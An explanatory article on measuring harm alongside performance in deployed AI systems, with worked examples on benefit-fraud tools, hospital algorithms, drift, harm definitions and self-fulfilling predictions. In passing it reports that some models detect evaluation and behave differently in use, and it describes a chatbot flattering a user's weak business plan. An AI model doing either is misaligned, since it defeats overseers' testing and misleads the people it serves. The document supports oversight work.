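# Tracking harm alongside performance in deployed AI systems, and automated correction at harm thresholds

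## How a deployed AI system is monitored and corrected

Harm monitoring of AI systems means counting the people a system's use leaves worse off and tracking that number alongside the system's performance. A hospital may know how often its software correctly predicts that a patient will deteriorate without knowing how many patients the predictions hurt. Harm monitoring also involves setting in advance a level of harm at which a person, or in some designs a machine, must change the system or switch it off. People can disagree about what counts as harm, but one example is a person being wrongly refused money or treatment.

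*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a system as deployed once it is in "at least partial working operation". The report gives several reasons why testing before deployment is not enough. Testers work in controlled settings, and real users do things the testers did not think of. Many current systems can also give different outputs for the same input. Some models can detect when they are being evaluated, so they may behave differently in use than they did in tests.

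### Scoring a system that sorts cases

Much of the vocabulary comes from systems that sort cases into two groups. In an invented example, a government office uses a tool to screen 10,000 benefit claims a week, of which 300 are fraudulent and 9,700 honest, and to suspend payment on those that look suspicious. In a typical week, the tool catches 240 of the fraudulent claims and wrongly suspends payment on 200 honest ones. Those 200 are false positives, cases the tool flags although nothing is wrong. The 60 fraudulent claims it misses are false negatives.

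Accuracy is the share of all cases that the tool classifies correctly. Here it catches 240 frauds and leaves 9,500 honest claims alone, so it is right about 9,740 of 10,000 claims, or 97.4%. Because fraud is rare, a tool that never suspended anyone would score almost as well, at 97.0%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are fraudulent. The tool suspends 440 claims and 240 of them are fraudulent, so its positive predictive value is 54.5%, and nearly half of the people whose payments it stops have done nothing wrong.

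The system usually sorts cases by a score, often a probability. AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well the scores rank cases. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true case has a higher score than a randomly chosen other case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Calibration measures how closely the predicted probabilities match how often the event happens. If a model is well calibrated, about one in five of the people it gives a 20% risk go on to have the event.

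A model can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) examined ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. In data from 894 women, it had a high AUC of 0.91, but there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. They also point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would not change the AUC, but a woman who almost certainly had cancer would then be advised against the more extensive operation.

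Good ranking does not guarantee useful alerts either. *AI Monitoring*, an article from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, describes a model for predicting which heart-failure patients would soon be readmitted to hospital. Its AUC met the usual standard, but when the oversight committee asked how often flagged patients were readmitted, most of the flags turned out to be wrong. The article gives no figures, so this is more an illustration than evidence, but it is plausible because even a model with a good AUC can produce more false alarms than correct ones when the event is rare.

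### Drift

All of these numbers describe a particular period. Drift is a change over time in the data, or in the outcomes they predict, that can make a system perform worse even if the system itself stays the same. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) attributes drift to changes in the inputs (a hospital starts to see different patients), in how common the outcome is, or in the relation between inputs and outcome. Its hypothetical example of a changed relation is a hospital that adopts new guidelines for treating low blood pressure. The same medication history then goes with different blood pressure readings, so a model trained on the old pattern makes errors.

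An unusually large example is the US Veterans Health Administration's Care Assessment Needs algorithm, which estimates the chance that a veteran will be hospitalized or die within 90 days and covers more than 5 million people in primary care. It was trained on data from 2016 and went into service in January 2019. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) kept the original formula fixed, recalculated every veteran's score for each December from 2016 to 2020, and looked at outcomes the following March. They had 27.8 million observations on 7.2 million veterans. The results for the years before 2019 are a reconstruction of how the algorithm would have performed, since it was not yet in use.

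The study focused on the highest-scoring tenth of veterans, a cut-off that several of the agency's operations use. Positive predictive value in that group fell from 18.3% to 14.3% over the whole period. The false positive rate, which is the share of people without the outcome whom the algorithm flags, rose from 8.5% to 8.8%. Across five million people, that increase amounts to 18,288 additional false positives. The study's yearly counts of correct classifications give an accuracy of 89.87% in both the first and last years. AUC was also stable, but calibration was poor among the veterans with the highest predicted risk, the group clinicians act on.

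A drop in the share of veterans who went into hospital or died, from 3.8% to 3.0%, explains most of this. The algorithm flags the top tenth by rank, whatever the general level of risk, so with about a fifth fewer events, more of the people it flags would have been fine. It still caught about 48% of the events, much as before. Kolla and colleagues also found shifts in the inputs, for instance from office visits to telehealth, but retraining the algorithm without those inputs did not reduce the drift.

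They link the sharpest changes to the Covid-19 pandemic and report no significant drift from 2016 to 2018. But in their yearly counts, the largest change, from roughly 18.4% to 15.7%, came between the scores of December 2018 and those of December 2019. Most of the 90 days after December 2019 had passed before the pandemic disrupted American hospitals, so something else may also have contributed. Some of the apparent errors may reflect successful care, because a flagged veteran counts as a false positive if extra care keeps them out of hospital. This is an instance of performativity, the effect of a system's outputs on the outcomes later used to score it.

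Because of the drift, a figure that managers relied on also became misleading. The agency tracks the proportion of veterans flagged as high-risk who receive a palliative care visit, which barely changed, from 2.9% in 2018 to 2.8% in 2020. Among those who received a visit, however, the share whom the algorithm had wrongly flagged as high-risk rose from 61% to 69%.

Nobody can say with confidence how common drift of this size is. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a practical guide for laboratories, cites work by Vela and colleagues, who saw performance degrade in 91% of 128 model-dataset pairs. The guide rightly warns against treating that figure as a forecast for any particular kind of tool.

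### The monitoring loop

A deployed AI system can get worse even when nobody changes it, so someone has to keep monitoring it and know what to do when they find a problem. The procedure is a loop of five steps.

1. Measure. The operator records the performance metrics and the harm rate, which is the number of people or events harmed divided by the number exposed over a stated period. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) separates checks on the incoming data from checks on the model's performance. The second kind requires the true outcomes, which often come late, cost a lot to collect or never arrive.
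2. Compare with a threshold. The operator sets the new figure against a baseline, such as the rate before deployment, and against a limit on how far it may move. At workshops that Rao and colleagues ran in 2025, practitioners named such limits as something the field still needs to establish.
3. Raise an alarm. Feng and colleagues recommend the control chart, a tool from factory quality control: plot the figure over time, mark the range of normal variation, and signal when the figure leaves it. A narrow range produces false alarms and a wide one delays the true ones.
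4. Correct. Somebody looks for the cause and then repairs, replaces, restricts or withdraws the system. *High Time for Pathology AI* asks for warning and stop thresholds, with temporary suspension where safety is in danger, and for a rollback plan (a way to return to an earlier version) with every update.
5. Check the result. The operator measures again in the same way, to see whether the harm rate came down and whether anything else got worse.

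The search for a cause in step 4 is easy to skip, but skipping it can lead to a repair that doesn't fix the problem. For example, recalibration is a standard repair for a model whose probabilities have become inaccurate. It stretches or shifts the scores but keeps their order. This would achieve little for the veterans' algorithm, because the agency flags people by rank and the same people would stay at the top. Kolla and colleagues make this point more cautiously.

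*State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring and correction in daily use at the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, where 17 in-house radiology algorithms run more than 10,000 times a week in total. The weekly run count fell to zero for two of the algorithms. One traces nerve pathways in brain scans. The description attached to the scans had changed, so the routing software no longer sent them to the algorithm. Support staff ran it on request until the team had rewritten the routing rules. The other outlines the prostate for radiotherapy planning. Changes to the clinic's technical systems had cut it off, and the team retired it because an alternative model was already in use. In a third case, a chart showed far more activity than expected for an algorithm that measures body composition. A single new user had been clicking on the wrong results, and the remedy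 was better training material.

The model was not at fault in any of the three cases, so automatically retraining it after every alarm would have fixed nothing. The charts count usage rather than harm, so they would not show a wrong outline on a scan. To catch such errors, the clinic depends on people, mainly the staff who review outputs and file a ticket when they see a mistake.

Few accounts are this detailed. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases up to February 2026 for empirical work on medical AI after the development stage. They included 18 studies, only some of them about live systems. They conclude that monitoring is easier to act on when it is tied to a set procedure for correction. This is plausible and fits Mayo's experience, but they say their conclusion is a synthesis and has not been validated as a standard.

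Legislators have begun to write the fourth step into law. *Article 20* of the EU's AI Act, as set out on the European Commission's website, requires a provider that has reason to think a high-risk system breaks the Act's rules to immediately bring it into line, withdraw it, disable it or recall it. The duty depends on a breach of the rules, and the article sets no number of injured people that would trigger it.

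### Decision threshold and harm threshold

The word "threshold" has two meanings in this field. A decision threshold is the score above which a system acts on a single case. A harm threshold is the level of harm, across many cases or in one grave case, at which people must examine or change the system.

Doctors using ADNEX often set a decision threshold of 10%, so that a woman whose estimated probability of cancer is 10% or more has the extensive operation. This threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that a cancer patient needed. Clinicians from different countries gave values from 5% to 40% when asked. Accuracy is a poor guide to choosing a threshold because it gives equal weight to missed cancers and unnecessary extensive operations. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected the model's probabilities, it missed fewer cancers at the 10% threshold,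 but its accuracy fell.

A hospital could apply the 10% rule correctly for every patient and still find after a year that far too many women had had unnecessary operations. It would need a harm threshold to decide whether to stop using ADNEX, since no individual patient's score can settle that. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI*, a proposal for small medical companies, gives an example of a system-level trigger, in which an alert followed by human review occurs whenever accuracy differs between subgroups by more than 10%. The reviewers might then, for example, move the decision threshold.

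### The benefits tool after an update

Suppose the benefits office updates the tool. It now catches 210 frauds a week, down from 240, and wrongly suspends 150 honest claimants, down from 200. Suppose also that 1,000 of the honest claimants are disabled. These figures are also invented.

| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught, of 300 | 240 | 210 |
| Honest claims left alone, of 9,700 | 9,500 | 9,550 |
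| Accuracy | 9,740 / 10,000 = 97.4% | 9,760 / 10,000 = 97.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 240 / 440 = 54.5% | 210 / 360 = 58.3% |
| All honest claimants wrongly suspended | 200 / 9,700 = 2.1% | 150 / 9,700 = 1.5% |
| Honest disabled claimants wrongly suspended | 20 / 1,000 = 2.0% | 90 / 1,000 = 9.0% |
| Other honest claimants wrongly suspended | 180 / 8,700 = 2.1% | 60 / 8,700 = 0.7% |

After the update, accuracy and positive predictive value are higher, and fewer honest people lose their money. But an honest disabled claimant is now four and a half times as likely to be suspended as before, and 13 times as likely as an honest claimant without a disability. An office that watched only the overall figures would miss this and keep the update, despite the 30 extra frauds.

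The update must have changed the tool's scores. A higher decision threshold could explain why the tool now suspends fewer people and catches less fraud, but with the same claims and scores, it could not increase suspensions in any subgroup.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to flag suspicious requests for advances on Universal Credit, the country's main working-age benefit. IBTimes UK reported in *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) that the department is testing another model to choose existing claims for review. The advances model refers requests to staff for a decision and does not suspend anyone itself. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering April 2024 to March 2025, compares groups by dividing one group's rate by another's, and treats any ratio outside 0.80 to 1.25 as notable. It found that the model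 referred older claimants more often than those aged 35 to 44, although the referrals of older people were less often correct. The department kept the model running and promised to retrain it and measure again.

The choice of trigger would matter a great deal to the invented office. Under DWP's range, the update would be flagged, because the ratio of disabled claimants' wrongful suspension rate to that of other claimants rises from 0.97, well inside the range, to 13, outside it. A rule that waits for a ten-point gap in accuracy would not be triggered, because among honest claimants the updated tool is correct for 91.0% of disabled people and 99.3% of the rest, a gap of 8.3 points. Both rules require the office to know who is disabled. DWP left disability out of its analysis because too few of the claimants its model had referred had answered the optional equality questions.

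## What counts as harm, and compared with what

A wrongful suspension is an error, meaning a wrong output, and not every error causes harm, so the benefits example simplified by counting every wrongful suspension as a harm. If staff spot one on Tuesday and lift it before the claimant's payment is due on Friday, the money arrives on time and the claimant may never hear about it. Another claimant might wait five weeks, fall behind on the rent and borrow at high interest. The tool made the same error in both cases, but only the second claimant is clearly worse off. Correct outputs can hurt people too. When the tool stops a fraudulent claim, the claimant's children may have less to eat.

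*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an AI incident as an event in which AI does actual harm, and an AI hazard as an event that "could plausibly lead to" an incident. It classes near misses as hazards, so the suspension that staff lifted on Tuesday would count as a hazard.

A rights violation may cause no injury. After its update, the invented tool suspended honest disabled claimants 13 times as often as other honest claimants. A disabled claimant whose money still arrived on time has lost nothing, yet the office may have discriminated against them unlawfully. Perset and Aranda list human rights violations as a kind of harm. An operator that looks only at how well off people end up would miss such violations, so it needs to count them separately.

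For counting purposes, a system harms a person if its use leaves them worse off than they would have been under a stated baseline. The operator names the respects that count, such as health, money or liberty. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the baseline.

### The comparative account

Philosophers call this idea the counterfactual comparative account, under which an action harms a person if they would have been better off, on balance, without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes it as the most widely accepted definition and turns it into a formula. The paper's main example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate.

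| Per 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Survive | 80 | 80 |
| Survive, but would have died untreated | 30 | 40 |
| Die, but would have lived untreated | 0 | 10 |
| Net gain in survivors over no treatment | 30 | 30 |

The third row shows the harm. Nobody who dies after treatment 1 would have lived without it. Treatment 2 kills 20 patients, half of whom would have recovered without treatment. Richens and colleagues say doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

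In simplified notation, the harm that an action does to one person is

harm = Σ P(y\*) × max(0, U(y\*) − U(y))

Here y is what happened to the person, and y\* is something that might have happened under a default action, such as no treatment. P(y\*) is the probability of y\*, given everything known about the case, and U is how good an outcome is for that person. The "max" sets the result to zero wherever the person would have done no better under the default, so one patient's gain cannot cancel another's loss. A patient whom treatment 2 kills had a 50% chance of surviving untreated, so if survival is worth 1 and death 0, the harm to that patient is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Treatment 2 kills one patient in five, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 per patient, compared with 0 for treatment 1.

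Swapping the two utilities in the formula gives the benefit. Richens and colleagues prove that the average gain over the default always equals benefit minus harm, which here is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2. Anyone who looks only at average outcomes will therefore have no preference between them. Richens and colleagues propose subtracting the harm a second time, multiplied by a weight, and any positive weight then favours treatment 1.

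The method was also applied to a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, counting a patient as harmed if their symptoms improved less than they would have at a dose of zero. A dose somewhat below the one with the best average result cut the expected harm by 90% and reduced the average improvement by only 2%. These figures come from a model fitted to trial data, so they show that the trade-off can be worthwhile but are not a guide to prescribing.

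Harm defined this way can't be observed directly, because nobody sees the same patient both treated and untreated. A trial of the two treatments would show 80% survival with each and 50% without treatment, and those figures are compatible with anything from 0 to 20 harmed patients per 100 for either treatment. Working out that one treatment harms 0 and the other 10 requires further knowledge of how they work. An operator who compares death rates before and after deployment sees only the net change, after harms and benefits have offset each other.

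Richens and colleagues also prove a more general result about scores calculated only from actions and outcomes, with no model of what would have happened otherwise. For any such score, under mild conditions, there is some change in the environment after which maximising the score leads to needlessly harmful choices, even if the system retrains. The proof does not show how often such changes would occur in practice.

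### Pre-emption, failure to benefit and the choice of default

Philosophers have heavily criticized the comparative account. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) quotes the philosopher Ben Bradley, who called the notion of harm "a Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted to replace it. Bradley considered two problems especially serious.

One problem for the comparative account is pre-emption. In Bradley's example, Batman drops dead of a heart attack a millisecond before a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so on the comparative account the heart attack did not harm him. Beckers and colleagues add a case in which a military drone bombs what might be a rebel camp but turns out to be a refugee camp. The rebels were about to destroy the camp, so the refugees would have died either way, but it seems absurd to say that the drone did not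 harm them.

Beckers and colleagues solve this with a more careful test of causation. When they imagine the world without the bomb, they keep some facts as they actually were instead of letting everything else play out. The rebels in fact killed nobody. If that is held fixed and the bomb is removed, the refugees live, so the bomb caused their deaths. Richens and colleagues reach the same verdicts by following only some of the causal paths from the action to the outcome, for example by leaving out the action's effect on what other people did. Beckers and colleagues object that this method has no rule for choosing the paths. That is a fair worry, especially where the person choosing works for the company whose harm figures are at stake.

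Bradley's other problem is failure to benefit. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs and decides to keep them. Robin would have been better off with the clubs, but Batman has hardly harmed him. For Beckers and colleagues, an event harms a person if two conditions hold:

1. The person's outcome is worse than a default level of well-being.
2. The event, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one.

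Robin had no reason to expect golf clubs, so the first condition fails. A waiter who gets no tip does fall below the default in the United States, because tips are a normal part of the job there, but not in a country where nobody expects them. The same reasoning applies to the benefits tool. Only honest claimants are entitled to the money, so if the default is what the rules entitle people to, stopping a fraudulent payment does not harm the fraudster. Whether it harms the children is less clear, and depends on what the office thinks they are owed.

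Richens and colleagues use a default action instead of a default level of well-being, and the two groups disagree about which is better. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines and the patient has a rare and terrible allergic reaction. If following the guidelines is the default action, the formula gives a harm of zero because the doctor did not depart from the default. Beckers and colleagues consider this plainly wrong. Richens and colleagues reply that anyone asking whether the drug hurt the patient should compare it with no drug. They see the baseline as part of the question, just as "effective" in a drug trial means more effective than something else.

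The definition of harm from Beckers and colleagues also has a counterexample. A soldier is drowning in view of two enemy snipers. If his officer tries to rescue him, the first sniper will shoot the soldier, and if the officer stays put, the second will. The officer stays put and the soldier dies, as he would have if the officer had tried to rescue him. But the definition lets us hold fixed the fact that the first sniper never fired. A rescue would then have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier. This seems to be a weakness of their approach, because they relied on the same freedom to hold facts fixed to solve the drone case.

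Neither group has a rule for choosing the default, and both regard the freedom to choose it as a strength. The choice can determine whether an action counts as harmful. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car is 8 seconds from hitting a stationary car. Its procedure for handing over control gives the driver, Bob, 10 seconds to respond, which is too long, so the car steers into the safety fence. Bob is hurt, though less badly than he would have been in a collision. If no injury scores 1, hitting the fence 0.5 and the collision 0, then with a default of doing nothing, the formula in *Counterfactual harm* gives a harm of max(0, 0 − 0.5) = 0. This result favors the manufacturer. Bob says that with a warning he would have swerved around the obstacle. If he is right and the default is to warn him, the harm is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

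Richens and colleagues show that the two definitions are nearly the same for one decision with one outcome, once everyone agrees on the default and the alternatives. Much routine monitoring involves such decisions, so the choice of definition matters less to an operator than writing down the baseline before anyone has seen the figures.

### Official definitions

Article 3(49) of the EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU-law obligations meant to protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of high-risk systems will have to report such incidents to the authorities.

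The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) adds a comparative test. An incident caused a harm if, without it, the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred, or probably would not have. This wording would resolve the Batman case, since a death from a heart attack is a different concrete event from a death by cannonball. The Act does not require a rights breach to be serious, but the draft would make breaches reportable only if they interfere significantly with people's rights on a large scale. A lender's system that excludes whole neighbourhoods would qualify, but one that wrongly turned down a single applicant probably would not. The draft also leaves out near misses and harms that come from unexpected mistakes by users.

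The OECD definition is much wider. It covers any injury to health, including mental health, with no minimum severity. It also covers financial loss, damage to reputation, harm to communities, breaches of labour and intellectual property rights, and harm from uses the system's makers never intended. Perset and Aranda do not require a comparison with what would have happened without the system. The system must "lead to" the harm, and two careful people could disagree about whether it did in a given case.

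In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, Hoffmann (2025) examines how harm comes about. Hoffmann works at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. She derived six mechanisms from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from press reports, and then tested them on a random sample of 200.

| Mechanism | What happens | Example from Hoffmann |
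|---|---|---|
| Harm by design | The developer builds the system to do harm | Apps that make fake nude pictures of real people |
| Misuse | A user turns the system to harm against the developer's wishes | Cloned celebrity voices speaking hateful text |
| Attack | An outsider interferes with the system | Prompts that get a chatbot past its safeguards |
| AI failure | The system makes errors, breaks down or is biased | An Arkansas algorithm that miscalculated home care for over 19% of recipients |
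| Failure of human oversight | Staff do not catch or overrule a bad output | Voice software that flagged 97% of English tests for UK visas as suspicious, over half of which reviewers then declared invalid |
| Integration harm | A working system does damage in its surroundings | Starbucks scheduling software that gave staff erratic hours |

AI failure played a part in 89 of the 200 sampled incidents. A tally of wrong outputs would miss many of the other 111, since a system that produces a convincing fake nude has not malfunctioned. But the sample is a poor guide to how common each mechanism is, because journalists prefer striking stories. Hoffmann suspects that integration harm in particular is underreported. Slow and diffuse effects, such as those of AI companions on people's relationships, rarely form a single incident, so the database mostly omits them.

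### Four hard cases

In an invented example, a hospital uses a tool instead of doctors to read scans. Out of 100 cancers, the tool misses 8 and the doctors would have missed 12, including 5 of the same ones. Compared with the doctors, the tool leaves 3 patients worse off and 7 better off. The 5 whom both would have missed are no worse off than with the doctors, although they are worse off than with a correct reading. Those 5 would probably not count as harmed under the European Commission's draft test, because one of its examples of indirect harm is a doctor who overlooks a condition they would otherwise have identified easily.

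Beckers and colleagues imagine a dispute over one of the other 3 patients. The family says that a human would have found the tumour. The hospital answers that the tool is more accurate overall, so the fair comparison is with what could have happened under the best available policy. The tool's accuracy is a good reason to keep using it, but it doesn't justify recording no harm, because under the hospital's baseline no miss would ever count as long as the tool beat the doctors on average. To identify these 3 patients, though, the hospital would need doctors to keep reading at least some of the same scans.

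Flattery raises the question of who judges whether a person is worse off. Suppose a chatbot praises a weak business plan, and the user gives the answer top marks but loses their savings within a year. Richens and colleagues take utility from the person's own preferences, so the result depends on when and about what we ask. The user has gained when the conversation ends but has lost a year later, provided that a frank answer would have stopped them from pursuing the plan. Using the later judgement seems right, and it doesn't require anyone to overrule the user. It is harder to judge the case of someone who would choose the flattery again, knowing they would lose their savings. Beckers and colleagues usually use the person's own utility too, but they leave room for another standard, as when a parent refuses a child ice cream. Applying another standard to adults means deciding that they are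 wrong about their own lives, and an operator that does this should say so openly.

Suppose a billing system overcharges five million customers by 40 pence each. On the comparative account, it has harmed five million people very slightly. An operator that ignores losses under £1 would record no harm, although customers lost £2 million in total. Perset and Aranda's definition includes a "series of events", partly so that small incidents can add up to a serious one. The Commission's draft fits the case badly. Its main test for harm to property is whether something has become unusable, and it sets a minimum of 5% of the purchase price, though according to a footnote, scale and monetary value should generally matter too. Simply adding up losses can also mislead, because two thousand people who lose £1,000 each also lose £2 million, and most of us would think that worse. Beckers and colleagues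 likewise argue that summing individual harms is not always appropriate. An operator should at least record how many people lost something and how much each of them lost.

Finally, a system can harm people who never use it. Chicago's police began using ShotSpotter, a network of microphones that detects gunfire, in 2016. Hoffmann cites a 2024 evaluation which found that the system led to about 70 dispatches a day, double the number before. Officers then took longer to reach people who had called 911, and were less likely to make an arrest. Callers would have waited longer even if the microphones had worked perfectly. The comparative account can include this harm by using response times before ShotSpotter as the baseline. But the effect is visible only in the averages, so no single caller can show that the system caused their delay. The operator also has to include these callers when it measures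 harm. Richens and colleagues call the affected person "the user", and a company that took the word literally would calculate harm per police officer with access to the alerts and leave out everyone who called 911.

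## How a system can score well while people are harmed

After its update, the hypothetical benefits tool wrongly stopped payments to fewer honest claimants overall, but its error rate for honest disabled claimants rose from 2% to 9%. Disabled people were only about a tenth of honest claimants, so the improvement for everyone else outweighed this increase in the overall rate.

An office can detect harm despite a good overall score by calculating the error rate separately for each subgroup. This is not enough if the score measures the wrong thing, or if people act on the predictions and so change the outcomes later used to check them.

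### Predicting cost instead of need

Many American health systems run care management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so algorithms help choose who gets them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one such widely used algorithm at a large academic hospital, with data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically selected patients with risk scores in the top 3%, and asked primary care doctors to consider any of their patients above the 55th percentile for the programme.

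The algorithm's label, the outcome it learns to predict, was the patient's total medical costs over the year. It predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. Even an operator who checked calibration separately by race would have found little wrong.

But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. This is because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, work, discrimination and distrust of doctors. An algorithm that predicts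 costs accurately will therefore give a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick White patient, as this one did without using race as an input.

To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally healthy. The share of Black patients among those automatically selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. This increase is probably larger than a better algorithm could achieve, because the simulation used illnesses recorded in the same year the algorithm was meant to predict. In a more realistic test, the researchers trained three new algorithms on the hospital's data, each with a different label, and examined the top 3% of patients ranked by each.

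| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Anyone who judged these algorithms by how well they find expensive patients would choose the first, even though it selects the fewest Black patients and finds the least illness. The industry judged them this way. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used algorithms, it measured accuracy by how well they predicted cost.

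Doctors corrected very little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and picking those with the most predicted illness would have given 26.9%.

The study measured who was likely to be offered help, but did not follow what happened to the people who missed out. Whether they were harmed depends on whether the programme works and on what their situation is compared with. They lost nothing relative to having no programme, but many sick Black patients lost a place they would have had if places were allocated by need. Comparing with allocation by need seems more appropriate because the algorithm's stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs, although the programme was also meant to save money.

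The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data from 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it tried a label that combined health with cost and left the rest of the model unchanged. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. New York regulators told UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum made the algorithm, to stop using it or show that there was no problem. The company defended its product, according to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* (2019).

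### When predictions change outcomes

A bank's model predicts that an applicant is likely to default, so the bank charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments push the applicant into default. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) uses this example in a review of 84 works on such effects, known as performativity. The bank's prediction is self-fulfilling. Other predictions are self-negating, as when a hospital learns that a patient is likely to be readmitted and prevents the readmission by arranging extra care. People can also react to a model directly. For example, a patient who knows that high-risk people get more follow-up care might exaggerate their symptoms.

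Drift can come from performativity or from an outside cause, such as an ageing population, and the two kinds could look identical on a chart of the model's accuracy.

Researchers have a standard way to score a model whose use changes the data, called performative risk:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, z is a single case, and ℓ is the model's error on that case. D(θ) is the distribution of cases once people act on the model's predictions, and E is the average over that distribution. Performative risk is therefore the model's average error on cases that its own use has helped to shape. It measures only error, so a model can score well by making bad outcomes easier to predict.

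### A harmful self-fulfilling prophecy

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show how this can happen with a hypothetical cancer centre. The centre gives palliative radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and specialists advise giving it to fewer people, so the centre decides to keep it for those likely to live longest. It builds a model that uses the growth rate of a patient's tumour to predict whether the patient will be alive in six months. People with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner. The model gives them a lower chance of survival, and the centre stops treating them.

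Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones. In the example, radiotherapy improves survival only for patients with fast-growing tumours, and the centre has withdrawn it from those patients.

Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind. These figures are invented.

| | Before: everyone treated | After: only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour, alive at six months | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
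| Fast-growing tumour, alive at six months | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| All patients alive at six months | 100 of 200 = 50% | 80 of 200 = 40% |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.71 |

Because the model gives only two different scores, 60% and 40%, its AUC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity, as van Amsterdam and colleagues show in an appendix. Sensitivity, the share of survivors who had the higher score, was 60 out of 100 before and 60 out of 80 after. Specificity, the share of non-survivors who had the lower score, was 60 out of 100 before and 80 out of 120 after. The AUC therefore rises from (0.60 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.60 to (0.75 + 0.67) / 2 = 0.71.

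Twenty more people die within six months, and the model looks better because they are people it had ranked as less likely to survive. Its accuracy also rises from 60% to 70%, if a score above 50% counts as a prediction of survival. Its average squared error falls from 0.24 to 0.22, so its performative risk is lower than its error on the original data.

van Amsterdam and colleagues define the two parts of the problem separately. A model, together with its decision threshold, is self-fulfilling if its AUC after deployment is at least as high as before. It is harmful if some group's expected outcome is worse under the new treatment policy than under the old one. The baseline is thus the earlier policy, and the comparison is between group averages.

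Their main result is that some models are both self-fulfilling and harmful, even in a very simple setting with these assumptions:

1. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, such as whether the tumour grows fast. The treatment and the outcome are also yes-or-no.
2. The earlier policy was to treat everyone or to treat no one.
3. The new policy treats only the group with the higher predicted probability of the outcome.
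4. The proportions of the two groups stay the same after deployment.

The AUC cannot fall if the treatment never lowers the chance of the predicted outcome in either group and no outcome is certain. Radiotherapy meets this condition because it raises survival for fast-growing tumours and leaves it unchanged for slow-growing ones. The policy is harmful if it withdraws a treatment that was helping a group or introduces one that hurts a group. Neither condition depends on the model's accuracy on historical data, so a high AUC before deployment does not protect against harm.

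The researchers also ran a numerical experiment, varying the size of the treatment effect and how much it differed between groups. Harmful self-fulfilling policies appeared without extreme values of either, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. The experiment used no patient data, so it doesn't show how common the problem is in hospitals. The closest real practice they mention is in small-cell lung cancer, where doctors use prognostic scores to spare patients with a poor outlook from treatment they expect to be futile. This harms patients only if the treatment would have helped them.

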